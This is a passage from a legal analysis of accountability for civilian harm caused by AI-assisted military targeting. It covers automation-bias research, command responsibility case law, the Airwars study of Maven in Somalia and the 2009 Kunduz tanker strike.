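Confirming that a person on Lavender's list was male has the same weakness. It would reveal that the software had picked out a woman by mistake, but not that it had picked out a male civilian. Extra time would not help a reviewer who could see only the software's conclusion, but one with the underlying reports might find an obvious error in a minute.

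Investigators can learn a lot from how often reviewers rejected targets. If staff know that a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers reject only one target in a thousand, the reviewers are missing nearly all the errors, unless analysts removed the bad targets earlier. To check this, an investigator would need records of the rejections at every stage, which a force that keeps only approved target files cannot supply.

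### Experiments on automation bias

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an early experiment on how readily people defer to a machine. Volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid. Some users also followed wrong advice from the aid even though instruments that were always accurate contradicted it.

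In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave them more prone to over-reliance than no course at all.

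*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used a task closer to targeting. Participants judged from images whether people were enemies or civilians, then decided whether to use lethal force. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially.

None of these experiments put serving officers in a real targeting cell, where training and the fear of killing civilians might make people more careful, and fatigue and pressure might make them less so. Evidence from medicine suggests that experience does not fully protect professionals. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths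 in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

In court, the defence could cite research on automation bias as evidence that a commander sincerely believed a wrong output, since sensible people often do. In a disciplinary case or a claim against the state, the same research shows that over-reliance was foreseeable. A force that knows about this bias and still gives its reviewers 20 seconds per target will struggle to argue that it took every feasible precaution.

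### The dispute over reasonable reliance

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable commander should rely on these systems more or less than commanders do now. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in the law of war, wants commanders to be more wary. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she accepts that such tools can improve situational awareness and sometimes protect civilians, but she worries that the tools turn proportionality, which requires judgement in context, into a calculation. As recommendations arrive faster and in greater numbers, commanders may stop exercising the judgement the law assumes they have.

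Her example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve a strike. It was meant to determine who decides, and does not make a strike below the number lawful. But suppose the cut-off is ten and the software estimates nine deaths. A busy commander may see a strike within the limit and never ask whether the target is worth nine lives. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to judge against the first number one sees.

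Others think that leaving useful tools unused is the greater danger. Herwin Meerveld and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* that the debate concentrates too much on autonomous weapons and neglects how decision support could make up for human weaknesses. Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer and law student, makes the legal case in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). The Pentagon's law of war manual requires decision-makers to assess the available information in good faith. Because systems such as Maven greatly increase that information, she argues that commanders who do not learn how fielded systems work, or fail to build them into their procedures, would fall short of this duty.

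Ezekannagha wants units to check regularly that their target databases are current, train staff to recognise incomplete inputs, and name the people responsible for updates. She does not say that commanders must adopt any particular technology or accept every recommendation. If operators cannot change or override the system's proposal, she argues, the system is effectively making the legal judgement, even when a human formally authorises the strike. She also expects more checking when there is more time, so a planned attack calls for more care than returning fire at a gun that is about to move.

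Her argument concerns fire against enemy artillery. A gun is a military object wherever it stands, so the main uncertainty is whether it has moved. A building can change its use without changing its appearance, so more sensor data may add little to what a commander knows about who is inside. Her conclusion about good faith can still apply to buildings, but the software's benefit is less certain there.

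Dorsey and Ezekannagha agree that a human must make the legal judgement, and much of their disagreement disappears when we ask what the commander used the software for. A commander is careless to accept a score without asking what it is based on, or to ignore a tool that could show within seconds when someone last verified a building or compare old and new images of it. A reasonable commander would use the software to look for evidence against the target as well as for it. The ICTY committee's remark about available technical means supports this, since it concerns identifying targets properly rather than finding more of them.

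Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whom Bo is answering, points to a limit on all these arguments. Criminal law already excuses a soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank, so he sees nothing new in excusing honest mistakes that involve a machine. Bo replies that calling something a mistake can hide failures in how an organisation chooses targets. She expects prosecutors to pay more attention to risks the accused could foresee and failures of supervision. But she warns against blaming whoever was nearest. In some aviation cases, pilots remained responsible long after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. An officer who clicks "approve" on the last screen in a long process could end up in the same position.

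### The clinic with the 2019 date shown and hidden

In the clinic case, the summary cited three sources that agreed but omitted the date someone last verified the entry. Suppose it had included the words "last verified in 2019" and everything else had been the same.

| Test | Date shown | Date hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target unlawful? | Yes, it was a clinic | Yes, it was a clinic |
| What did the commander believe? | It was a weapons store, according to an entry last verified years ago | It was a weapons store, according to three sources |
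| Was the belief honest? | Probably, though perhaps with a doubt that the commander put aside | Probably |
| Was it reasonable? | Doubtful without a newer check | More likely, unless the missing date should have prompted a question |
| Was more checking feasible? | Yes, if staff could get a recent image before impact | Yes, but the commander had less reason to ask for one |
| Attacking civilians, Rome Statute | Not proved | Not proved |
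| Attacking civilians, ICTY standard | Arguable recklessness | Not proved |
| Discipline for the commander | Strong case | Weaker case |

The Rome Statute charge fails in both versions. An old date is a reason to check a building, but it does not show that the building has become a clinic. The charge would succeed only with proof of something more specific, such as that the commander had read and understood an on-screen note that patients now used the building.

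The date makes the most difference to a charge of recklessness. If it was on the screen, the prosecutor can argue that the commander saw that the evidence was years old, had time to ask for a new image, and chose to take the risk. The commander can plausibly answer that the 94% score seemed to account for the entry's age already. That answer is harder to believe if the commander's instructors had explained that the score ignores dates. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander noticed the date, and a saved screen is not enough to prove that.

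If the system hid the date, the commander had no particular reason to doubt the label, and the charge of recklessness fails. A disciplinary board could still ask why an experienced officer approved a strike on a building without asking when anyone had last looked at it. The judges in the Hostages case told commanding generals to ask for more information when a report was inadequate on its face, and a target summary with no date arguably is. But the case would be stronger against the people who configured or tested the system, if they knew or should have known that it removed dates from target files.

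To determine which version is true, an investigator would need a replay of the commander's screen, or a saved copy of the summary with proof that it was the text on display. Rerunning the language model would not settle the question. Nor would checking the database or the surviving approval log, because in both versions the database held the 2019 date and the log would be identical.

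## Judging a superior who failed to prevent a crime

In the clinic case, a general two levels above the commander may never have heard of the building, but may have chosen the software, decided how many analysts would check its output, and set how many strikes the staff had to prepare each day. Command responsibility is the usual charge against someone in that position. Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that prosecutors have often used it when they could not prove that a leader ordered or took part in a crime.

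To convict a superior, a court must find a crime by a subordinate, the superior's effective control over that subordinate, knowledge or fault on the superior's part, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures. The Rome Statute also requires a causal link between the failure and the crime, and judges disagree about what that link means.

### A crime by a subordinate

A superior's guilt depends on a subordinate's crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. Most cases about false labels would fail on this requirement. As Bo notes, an accident involving military AI falls outside the definitions of war crimes when no human had the required intent or knowledge. If everyone believed the clinic's false label, the general had no war crime to prevent, however badly the general ran the headquarters.

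But a prosecutor needs only one guilty subordinate, who may be someone other than the person who approved the strike. Suppose an analyst recognised the clinic in a recent image but passed the file on because the unit was short of targets, knowing that the building was civilian and that innocent colleagues would destroy it. The analyst has committed a crime, and superiors with effective control over the analyst could face charges. The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) did not require prosecutors to name the culprit, as long as they could show that he belonged to a group under the superior's control.

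The mental element that a court requires of subordinates also determines which superiors it can convict. Suppose staff dismissed hundreds of warnings about old data without opening them. Under the ICTY's standard, which recklessness can satisfy, they may have committed the crime of attacking civilians, and their superior could be liable for failing to stop them. If the Rome Statute requires direct intent, as Bo believes, the staff committed no crime under it, and the superior cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

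Some strikes do not rest on a false intelligence picture. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls, and the military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. If the officers who approved it knew the harm would be clearly excessive, they committed an ordinary war crime, and a court could judge their superiors without any new theory about machines.

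### Effective control

The International Criminal Court (ICC) listed signs of effective control in its 2016 judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had fought in the Central African Republic. These signs include the power to issue orders that people actually follow, to discipline or remove members of the force, and to send it into battle and withdraw it.

High rank alone does not make an officer criminally responsible for failing to prevent a crime. The ICTY tried Sefer Halilović, one of the most senior officers in the Bosnian army, over murders that soldiers committed in the villages of Grabovica and Uzdol in September 1993. He had led an inspection team in the area, and prosecutors argued that he commanded the operation. The judges acquitted him in 2005 because the prosecution had not proved that he had effective control over the killers. They thought the influence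 he had fell short of that. The appeals judges upheld the acquittal in 2007.

Targeting software tends to divide control among several people. The general can order analysts to get a new image before every strike, but may be unable to change a software setting that a contractor manages. The official who runs the software programme can change that setting but has no authority over the analysts or the aircrew, and so is probably not their superior. A prosecutor could charge the general with failing to order new images, while the official would be liable only for their own conduct or for crimes by the programmers under them.

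### What the superior knew or should have found out

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months his troops murdered and raped civilians on a vast scale, above all in Manila. Yamashita said he had neither ordered nor known of these crimes, and American attacks had cut many of his communications. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945. It reasoned that a commander may be criminally responsible if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, and the army hanged him in February 1946.

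Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that nobody had charged Yamashita with knowing about the crimes, and that the Americans were condemning him for disorganisation they had caused. Lawyers still dispute whether the military commission inferred that he must have known or convicted him without proof of knowledge, but later courts have required more than the commission did to convict a commander.

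The ICTY's statute made superiors liable if they knew or "had reason to know". In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the appeals judges held in 2001 that a superior had reason to know only if information available to him would have put him on notice. The information could be general, and he need not have read it. The judges gave the example of a report that some soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. But a superior without any such information was not liable merely because he had neglected to look for it.

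The ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 thought that the Rome Statute's phrase "should have known" demands more. They read it as an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing, whatever information is at hand. The trial judges later found that Bemba knew of the crimes, so they did not need this reading to convict him. As the first section explained, the International Committee of the Red Cross sees little difference between the two standards.

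The difference would matter to a general who never had the software tested. If a test report showing that the software hides old dates lay unopened in the general's inbox, both standards could cover the case. If nobody ever ran the test, the ICTY's judges would look for some other warning, while the ICC could ask whether the general should have ordered the test. Miller, a US Army lawyer, takes the stricter view in *Command Responsibility* (2021), arguing that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have recognised as unreliable. On that view, a contractor's word that the data are current would give the general little protection.

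### Measures, hindsight and the causal link

Bemba had sent his militia across the border to support the country's president. According to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018), the trial judges convicted him over murder, rape and pillaging by his troops in 2002 and 2003. He had set up inquiries, but the judges found them inadequate and thought he mainly wanted to protect the militia's image. During one inquiry, armed soldiers moved among the interviewees. The ICC's full appeal judgment repeats the trial judges' list of measures he could have taken, including training and supervising the troops properly, investigating genuinely, giving clearer orders, keeping troops away from civilians and dismissing offenders.

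In June 2018 the ICC appeals judges reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes the majority's view that nobody can fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". The majority also held that judges must say concretely what a commander should have done, instead of listing possibilities in hindsight. It thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for Bemba to investigate crimes remotely in a foreign country, and noted that they had not linked his failures to the specific crimes. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction and disagreed with the majority about his measures.

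After this ruling, accusing a general of failing to ensure good data is too vague. A prosecutor would need to name a measure the general failed to take, such as ordering that no building be struck without a new image if its database entry is more than a year old. A general who set up a team to correct the database would have a reasonable defence even if the team did the job badly, unless the general knew it was failing.

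Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. The ICTY did not require this causal link. The Halilović trial judges reasoned that requiring one would in practice mean the commander had to have been involved in the crime. The Bemba trial judges thought the link exists if the crimes would not have happened, or not in the same circumstances, had the commander exercised proper control. They did not decide whether the Statute always requires that much, and the appeals majority reversed the conviction on other grounds.

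Records of other strikes could help settle causation in the clinic case. If the commander had already approved 50 targets with equally old dates clearly displayed, a general's order to display the date would probably have changed nothing. An order to obtain a new image might still have saved the clinic.

### Whether software can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that command responsibility can cover autonomous systems directly. According to Spadaro's account of their argument, a commander can direct, limit or withdraw a machine much as they would a soldier, and the machine can carry out the physical part of a crime by attacking civilians. They do not think the machine's lack of a guilty mind matters. Some scholars already accept that a superior can be liable when the subordinate has a personal excuse, such as diminished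 mental capacity.

Spadaro replies that commanders direct, limit and withdraw all their weapons, yet nobody treats other weapons as subordinates. An excuse applies in exceptional circumstances to a person who could normally be guilty, and a machine can never be guilty. The law also defines a superior's effective control partly by the ability to punish offenders or refer them to prosecutors, so she concludes that nobody can have effective control over a machine in this sense.

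Her argument is even stronger for decision support. A program that labels a building does not carry out even the physical part of the crime, because a human carries out the attack. That person's honest mistake means the mental element is missing. This differs from an excuse, which spares someone whose crime is otherwise complete.

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat systems such as Lavender and Gospel as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to have the software properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring the software and having a way to override it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, because the software is not sentient and does not make decisions autonomously. The proposal would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since they all influence which targets the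 system selects. They would be liable if they "should have known" of violations, which Scharf and Bazzy describe as a negligence standard.

The proposal would direct attention to the people who chose the training data and thresholds, who may have influenced the result more than the officer who gave final approval. But if the software decides nothing and every human made an honest mistake, the new "commanders" would be liable even though nobody had committed a crime. The officer who carelessly approved the clinic strike would go free because negligence is not enough for a direct war crime, while an equally careless programmer could go to prison. Spadaro thinks changes of this kind conflict with the principle of no punishment without personal fault.

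Scharf and Bazzy want judges to make the change by adapting existing doctrine. Defence lawyers would cite article 22 of the Rome Statute, which requires judges to construe definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A legislature could avoid that problem by creating a separate offence of negligently fielding a dangerous targeting system, with a proportionate penalty.

### The decision to field or configure the system

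A prosecutor can avoid the dispute about subordinates by charging the general for personally deciding to field the system, choose its settings or keep using it after bad results. Scharf and Bazzy, who reject strict liability, propose a version of this that would treat people who knowingly field high-risk systems as accessories to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

Their main precedent is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, who supplied weapons for an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to the crimes of a group with a common purpose. But Katanga helped people who meant to attack civilians. A targeting cell that honestly believes its labels has no criminal purpose for the general to assist, so accessory liability has the same gap as command responsibility.

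The charge is more likely to succeed if the general personally had a guilty mind. Suppose the general read test results showing that analysts approved strikes on schools and clinics when they could not see verification dates, and the general then removed the dates from the display to speed up approvals. The general knowingly took a serious risk with civilian lives, which may be enough under the ICTY's recklessness standard. The Rome Statute is harder to satisfy because, as Spadaro notes, the ICC's appeals judges have interpreted knowledge of future events as requiring virtual certainty.

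Additional Protocol I gives superiors a wider duty. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches of the Protocol, and a breach need not be a crime. Staff who skip a feasible check on a target breach the duty of precaution even if they honestly believe the label, so the general had a breach to prevent in the clinic case. The likely consequence is discipline for the general or a claim against the state. The Protocol also requires commanders to ensure that subordinates know their obligations. Spadaro argues that the Protocol's duty to take constant care to spare civilians implies that soldiers and commanders must understand how their weapons work. That reasoning applies equally to the software they use to identify targets.

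### Notice that a system is defective

The first time a system malfunctions and kills civilians, its operator will often lack the mental element for a war crime, and in that case there is no crime for which the superior could be liable. Spadaro points out that the operator and the superior are then both on notice of the fault. If a subordinate might commit a crime by continuing to use the system, the superior may have to withdraw it until it is fixed.

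A superior who knows that software makes mistakes does not necessarily know that subordinates will commit crimes. A prosecutor would also have to show why the superior should have expected staff to keep launching strikes without proper checks, in circumstances that made their conduct criminal.

| Information | What it tells the superior | Likely answer from the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The system often fails on a particular type of target, such as buildings with old entries | Engineers had corrected the fault, or the test conditions were different |
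| Error rates in use | Some targets are false, so reviewers should be rejecting some | An average does not show which target is wrong |
| Warnings about stale data | Particular entries need checking again | There were too many warnings for anyone to read |
| Complaints from analysts | Staff know of a problem and are carrying on | The complaint was about workload and did not mention civilians |
| Earlier strikes on civilians | The same mistake may happen again | The cause was different or still unknown |

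Complaints from analysts can be the best evidence because they show what subordinates knew. If an analyst reports that the cell is approving old entries without new images, the general learns about the defect and learns that staff are ignoring it, whereas a test report describes only the defect. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack technical expertise, so a plain-language complaint is harder for them to explain away than a page of statistics.

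Averages can hide what matters. Suppose testers run the system on 1,000 buildings, 50 of which have entries more than five years old. It mislabels 15 of those 50 and five of the other 950:

- all buildings: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% wrong
- buildings with old entries: 15 ÷ 50 = 30% wrong

A general who read only that the system was 98% accurate had little reason to worry about the clinic, but one who saw the accuracy figure for old entries had a strong reason to order checks on them. An investigator therefore needs the version of the report that reached the general, since the full results may have stayed with the engineers.

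### The Airwars study of Maven in Somalia

On 18 November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published the best available public evidence on harm after Maven's introduction. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's computer-vision models at Baledogle Airbase. The December 2017 date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of it.

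| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (153 × 25 ÷ 64), so more strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, which is weaker evidence because a few very deadly strikes can change the average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but if the rounded figures mean nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four.

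The study cannot show that Maven caused either change. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used it, and the study has no comparison with a similar place where the military did not introduce it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. The military also began to rely more on private contractors. Any of these could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and claims only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

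Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which also published the study, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company took over after Google left the programme in 2018, so it did not build all of the early models. According to Manson's book, the first generation of models correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

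Even when software correctly detects a vehicle, someone still has to find out who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

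The study cannot show that a superior had notice before the Minab strike, because it was published afterwards. But the military has long had better evidence than Airwars, including its own accuracy tests and records of which strikes used Maven. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone in the military had made the same comparison and who received the results. From now on, a senior officer who knows of the study has a good reason to ask for the military's data. From the study alone, the officer would not know that subordinates were about to commit crimes, because it counts civilian deaths, many of which may have resulted from lawful strikes.

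Such an officer can stop using the system after a bad strike until someone has found the cause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for making Maven a permanent programme in March without any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

### Fielding a system that keeps no record

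Suppose the general knew that the targeting software saved no copies of screens, could have had the contractor switch on a fuller log, and did not. The prosecution could argue that this was a failure to take reasonable measures. Spadaro lists "securing reports that military actions were carried out in accordance with international law" among the preventive measures courts have recognised. Without records, the general cannot tell whether staff are verifying targets, or who keeps dismissing warnings. Miller would require autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can effectively investigate unexpected actions, and the same reasoning applies to decision-support software.

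The prosecutor could also contrast the general with Yamashita, who lost track of his troops partly because the enemy had cut his communications. This general could have seen what the staff were doing but chose not to.

The defence would reply that a log records an attack but does not stop it. The Bemba majority would ask which crime a log would have prevented, and it might not have prevented the first unlawful strike. The general could have had good reasons for leaving the log off, such as limited bandwidth at a forward headquarters or the risk of an enemy stealing a file that lists every intelligence source. Strike reports, radio logs and staff testimony also existed, and armies have long used those in investigations. Finally, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a missing log does not establish one.

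The defence should usually win a criminal case about the first strike. Its position is much weaker if investigators have already failed to reconstruct a suspicious strike and told the general why. The general now knows that the headquarters cannot detect unlawful targeting, and switching on the log is the kind of concrete measure that the Bemba majority asked prosecutors to identify. If the same staff later commit a crime of a kind that the log would have exposed earlier, the causal link is also plausible. A general who switched the log off to hide what staff were doing would be in a far worse position, because that suggests actual knowledge.

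### Differences in national law

National courts may apply different rules. Under German law, a commander who knowingly lets subordinates commit an international crime faces as severe a punishment as they do. Germany also has a lesser offence for commanders who intentionally or negligently fail to supervise their subordinates properly. Having two offences makes it easier to match the penalty to the fault, but even the lesser one applies only if a subordinate commits an international crime.

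The United States has a command responsibility rule that includes the words "should have known" for the military commissions that try foreign detainees, but the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs its own troops, has no equivalent. A court-martial acquitted Captain Ernest Medina of charges over the 1968 massacre at My Lai in Vietnam after the judge instructed the panel that it could convict him only if he had actually known that his men were killing civilians.

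American authorities have relied more on dereliction of duty, which can also be punished without a trial. The Army fined and reprimanded Colonel Thomas Pappas for dereliction after guards and interrogators abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, where he commanded the military intelligence brigade. Dereliction carries far lighter penalties than a war crime, but the prosecutor does not have to prove that a subordinate committed a war crime.

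In the clinic case, the general could therefore be guilty of dereliction even if everyone in the targeting cell honestly believed the label. If a regulation required the headquarters to log what commanders saw, the general's negligent failure to have this done would be enough. Without such a regulation, the prosecutor would have to find the duty in the general's orders or in military custom, and the defence could argue that no one had ever told commanders to keep copies of their screens.

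## Judging a superior who failed to investigate and punish

In the clinic case, once the damage assessment shows that the weapon hit a clinic, the general has to find out whether a subordinate committed a crime, regardless of what the general could have done beforehand. But the best evidence of what that subordinate knew was the information displayed on a screen, and nobody saved it.

### What starts the duty and what satisfies it

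The duty to punish begins when a superior can reasonably suspect that a subordinate has committed a crime. The superior does not need proof, since looking for it is part of the duty. In case law collected by the Case Matrix Network, ICTY judges held that the superior must at least investigate or have someone else do so, establish the facts, and, if the superior has no power to punish, report them to the competent authorities. The superior need not impose the penalty personally but must take "an important step in the disciplinary process".

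Civilian deaths alone do not always point to a crime, but when a target file lists a clinic as a weapons store, something went wrong in verification. The general cannot tell whether it was an honest mistake or a crime without asking questions.

Referring the matter to a prosecutor can be enough. If the prosecutor then does nothing, the superior is not liable, provided the superior did not cause that failure, know of it or have reason to anticipate it. But a referral does not count if the superior knows that the authorities are not functioning or that their investigation will be a sham.

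The appeal judgment in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008) depended partly on whether such a referral had been made. Hadžihasanović commanded a corps of the Bosnian army. On 5 August 1993, soldiers from one of his brigades beat prisoners in a furniture shop in Bugojno and killed one of them, Mladen Havranek. A military disciplinary body punished the soldiers, but it could impose no more than 60 days' detention, and the trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović of failing to punish them adequately.

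The appeals judges agreed that 60 days was too little for murder, but they reversed the conviction because a police report dated 20 August 1993 showed that the municipal prosecutor had met European observers to discuss alleged war crimes, including Havranek's murder. This raised a reasonable doubt, because the brigade might have filed a criminal report with that prosecutor. The military prosecutor, who would have been the more appropriate recipient, testified that he had never received one. Hadžihasanović benefited from the chance survival of the police report, which a commander who keeps a dated copy of the referral would not have to rely on.

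The case of his co-accused, Amir Kubura, shows why courts treat prevention and punishment as separate duties. Kubura's brigade plundered the town of Vareš in November 1993. The appeals judges found that he had taken adequate steps to prevent the plunder, but upheld his conviction for failing to punish it. Three days after the plunder, he gave the soldiers leave and ordered the brigade to share out the seized property.

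A failure to punish can also contribute to a later failure to prevent. According to the ICTY, troops are likely to understand it "at least as acceptance, if not encouragement", which increases the risk of further crimes. Depending on the circumstances, the failure to punish may also mean that the commander had reason to know those crimes were coming.

Courts disagree about whether a new commander can be liable for failing to punish a crime committed before he took command. The ICTY's appeals judges required the superior to have had effective control when the crime took place. The Rwanda tribunal reluctantly followed them in the case of Augustin Bizimungu, who became army chief of staff about a week after soldiers and militiamen killed some 2,400 Tutsi civilians at Nyanza Hill in April 1994. The trial judges were satisfied that he knew or had reason to know of the massacre and could have punished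 the killers, but they did not convict him of failing to do so, and called this "a sharp indictment" of the case law. Judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone took the opposite view, that the duty begins when the new commander takes control. An officer who inherits an unexplained strike therefore risks liability if he does not investigate it.

### The state's duty to investigate

A state must investigate alleged war crimes by its own forces even if no commander refers a case. The Minnesota Protocol, a set of United Nations guidelines revised in 2017, also recommends assessing the facts, including the accuracy of the targeting, whenever an attack appears to have caused casualties. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must then conduct a full investigation. A suspected lesser violation calls for at least some further inquiry.

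Human rights law is more specific about the quality of the investigation. The European Court of Human Rights restated the test under article 2 of the European Convention, which protects the right to life, in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). An investigation must be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified, and identifying those responsible. The authorities must take reasonable steps to secure evidence and, where necessary, examine how the operation was planned as well as who fired. They must also act promptly, keep the investigators independent of the people involved, allow some public scrutiny, and tell the family the outcome.

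The state must make a proper attempt, but it does not breach the duty merely because the attempt fails. The Convention does not bind the United States, so relatives of the Minab victims cannot use it to obtain the Pentagon's unreleased findings.

### The Kunduz tankers, 2009

On 3 September 2009, Taliban insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents brought in villagers to siphon off fuel. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, learned of the hijacking from an informant that evening, and an aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight.

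When that aircraft ran low on fuel, NATO headquarters said it would send another only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although they were not, and two American F-15s arrived. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. He also rejected their advice to use heavier bombs. At 01:49 the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order.

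| Klein's source | What he took from it | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An informant, whom staff called at least seven times | Only insurgents were at the sandbank | The answers reached Klein through an interpreter and a captain |
| Video from the aircraft | The scene matched the informant's description | The F-15s' infrared cameras showed people as dots of heat, and the Taliban dressed like civilians |
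| An intelligence warning | Insurgents planned to attack the base with vehicles full of explosives | It gave a reason to fear the tankers but did not identify the people around them |
| The time and place | Civilians were unlikely to be there at that hour, at least 850 metres from the nearest village | A lawyer for one victim's family argued that many people were outside because it was Ramadan |

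The bombs killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many people died in all. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while the United Nations mission found that 74 civilians had died. Germany paid $5,000 per person to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people, without admitting a legal obligation.

In March 2010 the German federal prosecutor opened a formal criminal investigation of Klein and a sergeant who had assisted him. He questioned both men and two witnesses, and closed the case on 16 April. He believed Klein's statement that he had expected to hit only insurgents. The relevant war crime in German law required direct intent to cause disproportionate civilian harm, so Klein's belief ruled it out. The prosecutor ruled out murder because he considered the strike lawful under the law of armed conflict. He added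 that even if Klein had expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage, and that any breach of NATO's rules of engagement was irrelevant to criminal liability.

Other German bodies looked at different questions. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2011 that Klein had partly violated the rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it found his decision understandable. According to the German government, a preliminary disciplinary inquiry found nothing to reproach him for. The civil courts rejected Hanan's claim for compensation.

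Hanan then argued in Strasbourg that the criminal investigation had been inadequate. The prosecutor had closed it four days after Hanan filed a complaint, without hearing him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the strike even though it took place in Afghanistan, partly because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops. But the judges unanimously found that Germany had not violated that duty.

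The judges did find faults in the investigation. Klein took part in some interviews and site visits in the first two days, which he should not have done because the inquiry concerned his own decision. His subordinates made the first visit to the sandbank without the military police, who had not yet arrived, and found that local people had already removed the bodies. The judges thought these faults did not spoil the investigation because evidence that nobody could have tampered with supported the finding about Klein's state of mind. Investigators had immediately secured the infrared images from the F-15s and recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots. The judges also accepted that the exact number of dead civilians made no difference to what Klein had believed.

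The recordings proved less than this reasoning suggests. They covered the conversation with the pilots, but the decisive claim that no civilians were present came from the informant. Only one captain was there when the informant's answers came in, and the prosecutor's list of evidence contains no recording of those calls. The infrared images fit the informant's account but would have looked much the same if half the people had been villagers. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding of no violation unconvincing. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), a statement by a Berlin human rights group, expresses disappointment but welcomes the ruling that the duty to investigate extended to Afghanistan.

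### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

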